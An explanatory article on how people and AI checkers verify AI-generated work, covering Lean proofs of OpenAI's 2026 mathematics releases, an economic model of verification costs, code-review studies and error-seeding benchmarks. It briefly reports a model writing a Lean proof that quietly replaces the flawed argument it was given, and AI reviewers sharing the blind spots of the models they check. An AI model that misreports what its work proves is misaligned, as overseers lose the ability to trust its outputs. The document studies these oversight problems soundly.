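# Training and benchmarking people and AI systems to verify AI-generated work

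## What it means to verify AI-generated work

Verifying a piece of work means deciding whether it is correct and does what the requester asked for. The work may be a computer program, a mathematical proof or a market analysis, and the checker may be a person or a machine. Auditors and journal referees have long done this kind of checking, but AI systems now produce such work faster than people can read it.

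In a large example from mathematics, the AI company OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 6 October 2026. They fall into 372 families of related results, and many claim to answer open questions. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that the company withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI revised 14 more to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. The company had called the manuscripts raw research data and warned that results without a computer-checked proof might have faults, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre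 errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

### What a proof checker settles

The computer-checked proofs in the release are written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Infobae reports that about 42% of the main results have such proofs, while Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share at about a third of the results; the two may be counting different things. To use Lean, an author first writes the theorem as a formal statement in which every term has an exact definition, then writes the proof in steps small enough for a computer to check against fixed rules of logic. A proof with an invalid step fails to compile. If the proof compiles, and the author has added no extra axioms and left no gaps (Lean has a keyword, "sorry", that stands in for a missing proof), then the formal statement holds, regardless of the author's reputation or persuasiveness. The three withdrawn manuscripts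 had no Lean proofs, according to *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026).

Lean does not check whether a formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) point out in *The Faithfulness Gap* that a formal statement can be well formed and provable and still be the wrong theorem. For example, if a translator adds a condition that no object can satisfy, such as a number being both negative and greater than one, the theorem becomes easy to prove because it applies to nothing. *FaithSieve* (2026), a method for evaluating written proofs with the help of Lean, uses a language model to look for subtler errors, such as reversed implications and swapped quantifiers ("every lock has a key that opens it" becomes "one key opens every lock"), as well as for statements that are empty wrappers.

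For this reason *MathAtlas* (2026), a benchmark for translation into Lean, counts a formal statement as correct only if it both compiles and keeps the meaning of the text. Checking the meaning still tends to require a person. *M2F* (2026), which presents a system that converts textbooks and papers into Lean, had a human expert compare the theorem statements used for evaluation with the source. It used AI reviewers at most to decide the order in which statements were checked, since they may miss the same errors as the model that wrote the statements. The expert found nothing to change in the textbook statements, but the team kept no statement-by-statement record of the early audits, so outsiders have to take that result on trust.

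### The range of checks and their ground truth

A proof checker is one kind of verifier, meaning a program or model that accepts, rejects or scores work. Testing how well a verifier or a person judges work requires ground truth, the accepted record of whether each item is right or wrong. The source of that record varies a good deal between kinds of check.

Lean checks proofs against fixed rules of logic, so a person only has to supply a formal statement that someone has compared with the intended one.

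Programmers mostly rely on test suites. A test suite is an executable verifier that runs a program on chosen inputs, compares the results with the expected ones, and returns pass or fail. The expected results are its ground truth, and they cover only the chosen inputs. If the tests for a sorting routine never include a repeated number, a routine that discards duplicates will pass them all. Even so, Mohammad and Sheikh consider programmers fortunate because a program can at least be run, whereas no one can run an English sentence to check whether a formal statement matches it.

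Work can be compared with a known answer only when someone has that answer, as with exam questions and mathematics competitions. OpenAI gave its model roughly 4,000 problems, and International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* explains that open research questions, unlike competition problems, have no known answers, so checking is harder and slower.

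For the remaining work, the best ground truth available is the verdict of experts in the field, and that verdict can change. In First Proof, a challenge from early 2026, eleven mathematicians set ten unpublished research problems. When the organisers tried existing AI systems on them, the systems produced confident proofs for all ten, and two passed expert review, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. OpenAI also entered an internal model, and conceded in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness on such problems "is hard to establish without expert review". After hearing from experts, its chief scientist judged at least six of the model's attempts probably correct. Mathematicians then identified possible holes in at least one of the six.

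Records that look firmer can change too, so a checker's score depends on the answer key as well as on the checker. *Fyan* (2026) describes a system that translates whole documents into Lean and audits each statement for faithfulness. By the original labels, the audit wrongly rejected 39 good statements in a test of 300. After the researchers relabelled all 300 using a single criterion, the number of false alarms fell to 10. Some of the disputed Lean statements had been labelled faithful even though they were false, because they dropped a necessary condition. Part of the fall may come from the strictness of the new criterion, which allows a formal statement to differ from the text only by conversions that a reader sees at a glance. The people who relabelled the statements had also built the audit.

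### Checking the answer and checking the steps

The expression x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, because it equals (x − 1)²(x + 1), a square multiplied by a factor that cannot be negative in that range. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) deliberately wrote a bad proof of this claim. It factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the expression equals 1 but the factorisation gives −1. They asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to write this argument up in Lean. It returned a proof that uses the correct factorisation, and the proof compiled. The compiled proof establishes the theorem, but the submitted argument is still wrong.

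In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions and carries a prize of $1 million. The company published a paper and a Lean proof. Bastounis and two other mathematicians compared them and found that they differ in several places. One estimate in the paper controls the first m derivatives of a certain function by using m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest Lean theorem requires m + 5, so it is weaker, and its proof uses a different argument. The mathematicians claim only that the Lean code does not guarantee that the written proof is right, not that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct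 proofs.

Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem holds can rely on the Lean proof, provided the formal statement expresses the theorem correctly. The Lean proof is not enough for a mathematician who wants to use the estimate in another paper. That reader needs step-level verification, which judges each step of a solution as well as its final answer.

### Detecting, locating and repairing an error

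A failing test shows that a program has a fault, but it may give little information about which line is wrong and none about how to correct it. Detecting an error, locating it and repairing it are separate tasks, and a checker can succeed at one without the next.

A checker needs only one good reason to reject a proof. Repairing the proof means redoing part of the work, because someone has to replace the false step with a correct one, which may not exist. OpenAI repaired proofs in several of the 14 revised manuscripts, but it withdrew the three papers affected by the sign error, even though the error could be located exactly.

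Location also matters because errors spread. The audit in *Fyan* sends back each statement it rejects with a note about the place to fix, so a false alarm adds one extra round of translation. If the audit misses a mismatch, later proofs import the altered statement, and every one of them then certifies something other than what the document says. The two dependent papers in OpenAI's release went wrong in much the same way.

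Sometimes a checker can do all three. Axiom Math, a start-up, announced in November 2026 that it had formalised in Lean the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof takes up tens of thousands of pages. According to Quanta Magazine, the company says it found 96 errors in 47 published papers along the way, all minor and correctable. Independent experts told the magazine that they were satisfied with the company's formalisations.

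### Correctness and fitness for purpose

Work can also be correct without being what people wanted. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems, which are questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports the response of Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists the problems. He explained that "open" on his site means that he personally knows of no solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed. The announcement was false even if the mathematics was correct, because it claimed that the solutions were new.

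A formal proof doesn't show whether a paper credits the ideas it uses. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) describes ten results that OpenAI released on 1 August 2026 in a 249-page document, each with a proof that a machine can re-check. Experts who read the document told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. A proof checker also doesn't test whether people can follow a paper. According to Infobae, Roland Bauerschmidt, a mathematician at New York University, called some of the October manuscripts AI slop and told reporters that he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him.

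Outside mathematics, checkers may spend most of their attention on fitness. Shakiba and Chaffey (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, studied journals in which 145 first-year software engineering students recorded their work with AI tools. The students reported changing or rejecting an output 172 times. In 74.4% of these cases the problem was fitness, such as output that was too generic or did not match the project's scope, while 16.9% involved correctness problems. The course focused on design and requirements rather than conventional programming, which pushes the figures towards fitness. Students could also report only the faults they noticed, so the low share for correctness is not evidence that the outputs contained few errors.

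### When checking is easier than making

People often assume that checking work is easier than making it, and for some tasks it is much easier. Solving a hard Sudoku can take an hour, while checking a completed grid takes a couple of minutes. The checker only has to confirm that the printed digits are unchanged and that every row, column and box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. Similarly, finding two factors of 8,051 by trying primes in order takes 23 divisions, while confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. Computer scientists use the name NP for the class of yes-or-no questions where every yes answer has a short piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly.

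However, a small change to a claim can make it hard to check. A completed grid proves that a Sudoku has a solution, but checking that the solution is the only one may require searching through the alternatives.

Long arguments are harder to check because a single error is enough to make a proof flawed, so the checker has to examine every step. Suppose a proof has 200 steps and a careful reader judges each one correctly 99% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that the reader judges all 200 correctly is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13%. Even if the proof is flawless, the reader will raise two mistaken objections on average.

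Checking a long proof can take months or years. In 2013 the mathematician Harald Helfgott claimed a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. The first version had problems, the repaired argument grew to more than 500 pages, and formal verification came only in November 2026, according to Quanta Magazine. OpenAI said its model needed about 88 hours to find its Navier–Stokes solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it, Mint reports. Mathematicians were still trying to follow the argument two months later. OpenAI has since claimed a result on another prize problem, the Yang–Mills problem in mathematical physics, with a 1,147-page proof. Hindustan Times reports that the company is keeping the proof private while five physicists try to convince themselves that it is correct. Machines can now do part of the checking quickly, but only where someone has found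 a way to put the work in a form that they can check. The rest requires expert readers, whose time is scarce and expensive.

The main obstacle to verifying a forecast is time rather than effort. An AI system can write a ten-year projection of electricity demand in a minute, and a reviewer can examine its data and reasoning but cannot yet compare it with actual demand. Even once the outcome is known, it may show little about the quality of the forecast. If a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance and the event does not happen, the forecast may still have been a good one, so a reviewer has to compare many forecasts with their outcomes.

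### Two kinds of checker

Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI systems that may outperform their supervisors at the task. Some of these methods improve the judge's skill, while others make the work easier to judge. Debate does the latter by having two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge.

Either a person or a machine can verify AI-generated work, so the field has to develop both human and machine checkers. Human checkers can say what they wanted, which makes them hard to replace for judging meaning and fitness for purpose, but they are slow and get tired. Machine verifiers are fast. Some, such as Lean and test suites, are executable and work only when someone has specified the task exactly. Others, called generative verifiers, are language models that write out their check before giving a verdict. They can check ordinary written arguments, but they can also make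 the same mistakes as the model whose work they judge. Training or testing either kind of checker requires a supply of work in which someone has already established what is right and what is wrong.

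## Why the capacity to check is scarce

Companies can buy more computing power to multiply AI output, but people take years to learn to check it well. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) build an economic model around this difference. They argue that people can benefit safely from AI-generated work only to the extent that they can afford to check it, and that automation leaves people with less of the experience they need to check it. The model is theoretical, so the reliability of its results depends on the equations it assumes.

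### What a check costs

For each task, the model compares the cost of having an AI system do the work with the cost of having a person verify it. The first cost falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost to verify is

c_H = w(S) · t_fb / S

Here S is the checker's stock of experience, w(S) is the wage of someone with that much experience, and t_fb is the delay before people find out how the work turned out. A programmer learns of a compiler error in milliseconds, while an investor may wait years to learn whether backing a start-up was a mistake. The formula divides the delay by S because an experienced checker can often foresee how the work will turn out.

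Suppose an expert with S = 10 charges $1,000 a day and checks work whose faults would take 30 days to surface. The formula gives a cost of $1,000 × 30 / 10, or $3,000. Reading the work might take only an afternoon, but Catalini and colleagues also count the time the expert remains answerable for undiscovered errors.

A firm will pay for the check only if it costs less than the firm's verification budget, the most it is willing to spend on checking. With a budget of $5,000, the firm in this example pays for the check. If the faults took 60 days to surface, the check would cost $6,000 and the firm would skip it. When a task is too expensive to check but cheap to automate, the firm still profits by using the AI system's work unchecked. The paper calls this combination the "runaway risk zone".

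More experience doesn't always make checking cheaper, because wages rise with it. If an expert with twice the experience charges three times as much, the check costs 50% more. Catalini and colleagues expect this to happen in fields where very few people can judge the work. The formula suits investments better than mathematics because it has no separate term for the length or difficulty of the work. Under the formula, a 1,000-page proof costs more to check than a short one only if the wage or the delay is greater.

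### How experience builds up and wears away

The model's second equation describes how the stock of experience changes over time:

dS/dt = δ · T_e^γ · (T_m + σ · T_sim)^(1−γ) − d · S

The left side is the rate at which experience grows or shrinks. On the right, T_e is time spent in education, T_m is time spent on real work of the kind that AI systems can learn to do, and T_sim is time spent on simulated practice, where people do tasks mainly to learn. The fidelity σ, between 0 and 1, sets how much an hour of practice counts compared with an hour of real work. γ, also between 0 and 1, sets the weight of education relative to work and practice. δ scales how quickly all this learning adds to experience, and d is the rate at which experience fades or goes out of date.

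The equation multiplies education by hands-on time, so neither can fully replace the other, and a person with no work or practice gains nothing from lectures alone. Junior staff have usually got their hands-on time from routine work, which firms now have reason to automate. Catalini and colleagues call the result the "missing junior loop". As evidence they cite a 2025 paper by Brynjolfsson and others, which found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. That finding is about jobs, not the loss of expertise that the model predicts would come later.

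If the inputs stay constant, experience settles at the level where gains and losses balance:

S = δ · T_e^γ · (T_m + σ · T_sim)^(1−γ) / d

The table uses the illustrative values δ = 1, d = 0.1, γ = 0.5 and T_e = 1. A value of 1 for education or work means the usual amount. The last column uses the earlier example of a 30-day check at $1,000 a day, with the wage held fixed.

| Real work (T_m) | Simulated practice (T_sim) | Fidelity (σ) | Experience (S) | Cost of the check |
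|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | – | 10 | $3,000 |
| 0.1 | 0 | – | about 3.2 | about $9,500 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | about 7.4 | about $4,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 10 | $3,000 |

When AI does 90% of the real work, experience falls by about two-thirds and the check costs more than the $5,000 budget. Practice at half fidelity brings the cost back within budget, and practice at full fidelity returns it to its original level.

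The decline would also be slow. If d = 0.1 means that a tenth of the stock fades each year, experience takes about seven years to fall halfway from 10 to 3.2. A firm that stopped training juniors today would therefore notice little at first.

The size of the fall depends heavily on the assumed values. With γ = 0.9, which makes expertise mostly a matter of education, the same loss of work lowers S only from 10 to 7.9. With γ = 0.1, S falls to about 1.3. For their formal proofs, Catalini and colleagues use a simpler equation that adds work and practice together and leaves out σ. In that equation, S falls from 10 to 1. Experience declines in every version if nothing replaces the lost work, but the decline ranges from modest to severe.

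The paper also describes a "codifier's curse" that affects people who are already experts. When a lawyer corrects an AI-drafted contract, the correction becomes training data, and a later system may not need that correction. Each expert still has a reason to take the work, because a competitor would otherwise accept it. The lawyer keeps the skill, but the range of work that requires it shrinks.

### Records that shorten the wait

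Practice lowers the cost of a check by raising S, and better records can lower it by shortening t_fb. Catalini and colleagues use the term "verification-grade ground truth" for records that can quickly settle whether a claim is right or a system has failed. Such records include audited traces of what AI systems did, registries of incidents, archives of outcomes, and logs that show where a result came from.

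An engineer who reviews an AI-generated bridge design can't wait thirty years to see whether a joint cracks. A registry of earlier failures and near misses, with their causes, might show within an hour that similar joints cracked under similar loads. The same records could supply test items for a practice environment, because they show which work was wrong and why.

Markets will probably produce too little verification because a firm pays the full cost of its own checking but receives only part of the benefit. Its tools, precedents and safety knowledge also help other firms, and outsiders bear much of the harm when unchecked work fails. Suppose an audit costs $40,000 and would prevent $100,000 of harm. Society would gain from the audit, but a firm that bears only 20% of the harm would be spending $40,000 to avoid a $20,000 loss, so it skips the audit. If buyers also can't tell checked work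 from unchecked work, careful firms lose sales to cheaper rivals.

The argument is weaker for records that a firm can keep to itself. Catalini and colleagues advise companies to invest in this kind of ground truth because it lets them insure more of their AI systems' work and is hard for competitors to copy. Firms may therefore build good records and refuse to share them. They also have reasons to hide failures, such as embarrassment and lawsuits. The shortage would then be mainly of public records.

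To address both problems, Catalini and colleagues want governments to treat verification infrastructure and ground truth as public goods and to widen access to simulated practice. This would mean publicly funding practice environments and open benchmarks on which anyone can test a checker. They also recommend strict liability and mandatory insurance, which would make firms bear more of the harm and so spend more on verification. The case for the funding depends on their model, especially its claims that checking does not keep up with output and that people learn less when AI does their work.

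### Review at a company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before anyone merges it into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies the company's records from January 2024 to April 2026, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

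The company reached its goal in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled.

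The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to about 21%. Silent approvals, in which a person accepts the change without comment, held steady at about half of all pull requests.

More pull requests went unreviewed because there was much more to review, not because reviewers did less. The median reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month and gave roughly twice as many approvals without comment. If the percentages and the growth in volume start from the same months, about nine times as many pull requests went without human review at the end as at the beginning.

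He and colleagues also compared AI-authored pull requests with others by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size. After the goal was announced, the AI-authored ones were no less likely to get a human review. They received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merging. The thinning of review at this company therefore appears to have affected human-written code as well as AI-written code.

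The researchers found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reverse an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the codebase. These measures are coarse and miss faults that nobody has noticed, as well as code that will be hard to maintain. Under the model, faults with a long delay would not have surfaced yet, so the figures are evidence only against quick damage.

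The study covers one firm, and its review figures show a trend, not an experimental result. The firm was also unusually favourable to AI and set no limit on spending for AI tools, and He and colleagues consider their estimates of the output gain closer to an upper bound than to an industry average. A larger sample shows a milder change. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. Throughout the period, people reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate was typically lower for those with traces of AI, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points, but weighting the data by contributor removes the gap.

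The exception is a group that the study calls fleet operators, apparently people who run many coding agents at once. Their review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Human comments per thousand lines also fell for every kind of pull request. The study suggests that reviewers may be paying less attention, but the figure would also fall if programmers and their tools started writing longer code for the same job.

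Both studies support the claim that human review fails to grow in step with output. Neither measured whether the reviewers' experience declined.

### What developers learn when AI helps them

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested learning directly in a randomised experiment with 52 developers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Each developer had up to 35 minutes to complete two coding tasks with Trio. Half could use a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could write the full correct code on request. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI on Trio's concepts, reading code and finding errors in it.

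The group with AI scored lower, averaging 50% compared with 67% for the group without, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The paper also reports a gap of 17%, but the difference it gives in points, 4.15 out of 27, is closer to 15%. A gap this large would arise by chance about one time in a hundred if AI made no difference. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, too small a difference to rule out chance, although four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task.

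The widest gap was on the debugging questions, which test the skill closest to verification. Shen and Tamkin think the participants without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to resolve them alone. This part of the analysis was exploratory, meaning the researchers had not committed to it before seeing the data.

Screen recordings showed large differences within the AI group. Four people handed all the coding to the assistant and averaged 39% on the quiz. Four others repeatedly asked it to find faults or confirm that their code was right, and they averaged 24% and took the longest. Seven people asked only conceptual questions and fixed their own errors, and they averaged 65%, about the same as the group without AI. Two people had the assistant write the code, then questioned it until they understood the result, and they averaged 86%. These groups are tiny and people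 chose their own approach, so the stronger developers may have preferred to ask questions.

The experiment also has limits that matter for the model. The quiz came minutes after a short task, so it can't show what the developers would have known a year later, and it did not include reviewing a full piece of AI-generated work. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from working with agents that complete whole tasks unprompted, which have since become common, but they did not test this.

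*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews several other trials, whose results are mixed. In a trial with 211 people, Contractor and Reyes found that access to an assistant raised later test scores without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gains went mainly to people who asked for explanations. Fan and colleagues found that, among 117 people, those who used ChatGPT wrote better essays but showed no detectable difference in knowledge. A set of trials with 1,222 participants in total found that AI help worsened later performance without AI, mostly among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. Evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to interpret. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) finds that newer groups of users practise differently from earlier ones, in a way consistent with AI help, but the data do not establish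 that AI caused the difference.

The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the one in the model, which is that people tend to learn less when they let AI do the thinking but may lose nothing, or even gain, when they use it to understand the work. Shen and Tamkin's result also suggests that people can keep routine work and learn less from each hour of it. The model leaves out this possibility because it assumes that a person either does the work or loses it to a machine. As a result, counting the hours that juniors still work could overstate how much they are learning.

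### Objections to the model

The case for funding practice environments depends on σ, the value of practice relative to real work, which Catalini and colleagues assume rather than measure. If σ were 0.1, the 0.9 units of practice in the table would raise S only from 3.2 to 4.4. Even at σ = 0.5, getting back to 10 would take 1.8 units, twice as much practice to fund as at σ = 1. To measure σ, researchers could randomly assign trainees to equal hours of real work or simulated practice, then test both groups on checking unfamiliar work. The section on practice environments covers measured gains from practice alone, which do not show how practice compares with real work. σ probably also varies between fields, since a simulator can reproduce a software bug more easily than a failed merger.

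The paper also argues that simulated practice can bring people up to the current edge of knowledge but not beyond it, because a machine could learn to do any task that someone can simulate perfectly. If this is right, practice environments would be least useful for checking research that is new to everyone.

It is also unclear whether doing a job is the best way to learn to check the work. The model has a term for time spent steering and verifying AI systems, but leaves it out of the equation for experience. The equation therefore implies that a reviewer who spends ten years reading other people's code and finding out which verdicts were wrong would learn nothing from it, which seems implausible.

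In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the people who met and fixed more errors did better at debugging, which offers some support for learning by doing. But no group practised checking. A trainee might see one serious fault in a month of ordinary work and thirty in an afternoon of well-chosen examples. If so, a trainee could learn more from an hour of practice than from an hour of work, and σ could exceed the model's ceiling of 1. Catalini and colleagues partly concede this when they write that simulated environments could far exceed the efficiency of learning on the job.

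Machine verifiers pose a different challenge, because they may lower the cost of checking faster than human experience declines. The company that He and colleagues studied had already moved much of its review to machines without a visible rise in reversed changes. Catalini and colleagues also expect the cost to fall, and in one version of their model, a firm uses whichever is cheaper, a human check or an AI check, with the cost of the AI check approaching zero as computing power grows. But they argue that the AI check may be a bad one, because a checker that shares the blind spots of the system that produced the work will accept that system's mistakes. The firm then believes it has verified more of its work while more errors get through. The model includes a large penalty for these shared mistakes, but the size of that penalty is another assumption.

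That answer has less force against executable verifiers. Lean shares no training data with the model that wrote a proof, and Catalini and colleagues themselves list mathematical proofs among the things that people can check with little effort. In their economic model, any check that a machine can do reliably, such as a software test, counts as ordinary automated work, and human verification is whatever checking remains. By that definition, the remaining work will always need human checking. Better machine verifiers could make that remainder very small, though the model does not predict how small.

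## How errors are planted and checkers scored

Researchers build practice sets and benchmarks for checkers the same way. They collect work, establish and label where it is wrong, mix wrong items with correct ones, hide the labels from the checker, and compare the checker's verdicts with the labels. For practice sets, they also reveal the labels afterwards so that people can learn from them.

For *EduPanel* (July 2026), Dong, Lin and Lee built an AI judge that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience first rated 12 videos on their own. Before showing them the judge's scores and reasons, the researchers replaced 34 of the 120 AI scores with scores at least two points higher or lower. The raters then recorded how far they agreed with each score. They knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had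 planted errors.

Establishing where the work is wrong is usually the hardest part. Even in this small study, the researchers discarded 8 of the 34 planted scores because the experts disagreed on the right score or because spotting the error required knowledge from outside the video.

### Four sources of known errors

The simplest way to get a known error is to add one to correct work. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), a study of language models as reviewers, planted five errors in each of 30 pieces of work and recorded each error's position, severity and correct answer. A program can also plant errors by rule, for example by changing "<" to "<=" in code. Language models can plant subtler ones. *FormalRx* (2026) used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to plant errors in formal translations of mathematical statements. The model made about 70,000 altered translations from about 17,000 faithful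 ones. Around 56,000 of the altered translations compiled, and 52,521 remained after a second language model checked the labels.

Planting errors takes little effort, but some planted changes do no harm, so the labels that mark them as errors are wrong. *Fault-Based Testing* (2007), a textbook chapter, gives the example of a program that stops when a counter is at or above a limit. Changing the condition to "exactly at the limit" doesn't affect the program's behavior, because the counter rises by one each time and can't skip the limit. No general procedure can find all such harmless changes.

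The supposedly correct work may already contain errors before any are planted. While writing the chapter, its authors found a real fault in their example program, which one of them had been using regularly. *When Does a Second Model Help?* counts a false alarm against a reviewer who finds an error that was already there.

Another approach is to have experts label natural errors, meaning those the maker introduced without being asked to. These errors are realistic, but labelling them takes a lot of expert time, and experts miss some errors and disagree about others. Among the mathematics benchmarks in the next section, PRMBench plants errors in correct solutions, whereas Hard2Verify has people label the errors in solutions that AI models wrote.

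Natural errors can also be scarce. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026) tests AI verifiers that review an AI agent's planned actions before the agent takes them. The researchers collected every natural error the agent made across the full set of tasks and got 31 usable cases. The verifier caught 9.7 percentage points more of them when it reviewed three steps together instead of one, but the plausible range ran from 3.2 points fewer to 25.8 points more. The researchers also tried a benchmark with human-labelled errors, but its agents had carried out each step before planning the next, so a verifier shown several steps at once often couldn't judge the later ones without the results of the earlier ones.

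Authors sometimes label an error themselves by admitting it, as OpenAI did when it withdrew three of its mathematics manuscripts. These labels take little work to collect, and the errors are real ones that the authors initially missed. However, admissions cover only errors that someone noticed, and a paper without a correction may still be wrong. An AI checker may also have read the correction during training, so researchers need cases more recent than the checker's training data.

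Finally, people can run the work and see whether it fails. Once someone has written the tests, this finds real errors with little effort, but it works mainly for code. A failed test is strong evidence of a fault unless the expected result is wrong, while a passed test is weaker evidence that the work is correct. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) reports that the tests in LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, pass some faulty programs. Tests written by language models missed faults in human-written code much more often than faults in AI-written code. AI models tend to repeat similar mistakes, while people's mistakes are more varied.

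| Source of known errors | Cost | Realism | Main problem with the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded by a person, rule or model | Low | Uncertain | The change may be harmless, or the original may already be wrong |
| Natural errors labelled by experts | High | High | Experts miss errors and disagree |
| Errors later admitted by authors | Low, but supply is limited | High for errors that people notice | Work without a correction may still be wrong |
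| Failures shown by running the work | Low once tests exist | High, mostly for code | Work that passes may still be wrong |

One error is enough to make an item wrong, so the labels used to measure how many errors a checker catches tend to be more reliable than those used to measure its false alarms.

### Estimating how many errors remain

Seeded errors have a second use in software testing, which is to estimate how many natural errors a program still contains. Testers plant some errors, look for errors of any kind, and count how many of each they find. The estimate is

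total natural errors ≈ natural errors found × seeded errors ÷ seeded errors found

Suppose testers plant 20 errors and find 15 of them, along with 30 natural errors. They have found 75% of the planted errors. If they have also found 75% of the natural ones, there were about 40 natural errors in total (30 × 20 / 15), and about 10 remain.

Wildlife biologists estimate fish populations in the same way, and *Fault-Based Testing* uses this comparison to explain where the estimate goes wrong. If biologists release 1,000 tagged chub into a lake, and anglers later catch 50 of them along with 300 untagged chub, the lake has about 6,000 untagged chub. Biologists can use the tagged chub to estimate the number of trout only if trout are equally easy to catch. Likewise, testers can use seeded errors to estimate the number of natural errors only if both kinds are equally easy to find.

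If the testers in the example found 75% of the seeded errors but only half of the natural ones, the program had 60 natural errors and 30 remain, three times the estimate, so the program looks safer than it is. Seeded errors that are harder to find than natural ones would make it look less safe than it is.

Planting only a few errors adds further uncertainty. Even if planted and natural errors are equally hard to find, catching 15 out of 20 planted errors is consistent with a true catch rate of about 53% to 89%. Between 4 and 26 natural errors could then remain. Planting more errors narrows the range but leaves more to remove. In an exercise from Simon Fraser University's *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, testers find 73 of 100 seeded faults and 219 natural ones. The formula gives 300 natural faults, which would leave 81 in the program, along with the 27 seeded faults that the testers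 missed.

Testers can estimate the total number of errors without planting any by comparing what several inspectors find. If one inspector finds 20 errors, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, the second inspector found half of the first one's errors. Assuming the second inspector also found half of all the errors, there are about 30 in total. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models* tested estimates of this kind on real software engineering data and found that they tended to be too low, especially with fewer than four inspectors. One likely reason is that inspectors tend to find the same easy errors, so their lists overlap more than they would by chance.

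### Whether seeded errors are easier to find

The evidence is mixed on whether seeded errors resemble natural ones. *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* describes an experiment with 17 Pascal programs that different people had written for the same task. The researchers made 408 versions, each with one seeded error, and measured how long each version ran before it failed. Some errors of each kind were very hard to detect, which suggests the two kinds are roughly comparable. But errors of the same type varied a lot in difficulty, and occasionally a seeded error corrected a natural one.

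Software and people get different results when checking spreadsheets for errors. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2010) used 44 spreadsheets in which business students had projected a company's income. The exercise had one right answer, which made the errors easier to identify. Other students, working without help, found 54 of the 97 errors (56%), which is within the 50% to 80% range that people usually achieve on seeded errors.

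Five more students, who knew where the errors were, judged whether two automatic checking tools had usefully flagged them. They counted five useful flags out of a possible 970. In an earlier study with seeded errors, three such tools had scored between 65% and 84%. Aurigemma and Panko suggest that the earlier researchers had mostly planted the kinds of error that the tools are designed to detect. In Aurigemma and Panko's own spreadsheets, 84% of the errors were planning errors, in which the student had the wrong calculation in mind. Software can miss these errors because a formula that carries out the wrong calculation can still look normal.

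The tools may not be as bad as this suggests, because the students assessed only two of them and ignored features such as maps of a spreadsheet's structure. In another study, of 50 spreadsheets from real businesses, tools identified about 80% of the errors found. But the inspectors spent an average of only 3.25 hours on each spreadsheet, so they may have missed many planning errors.

Language models can also do well on seeded errors and badly on natural ones. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) trained models to notice and correct errors inserted into solutions to simple tasks. The models did much worse on the kinds of errors they made themselves. For the Gemma and Llama models, the gap was more than 40 percentage points.

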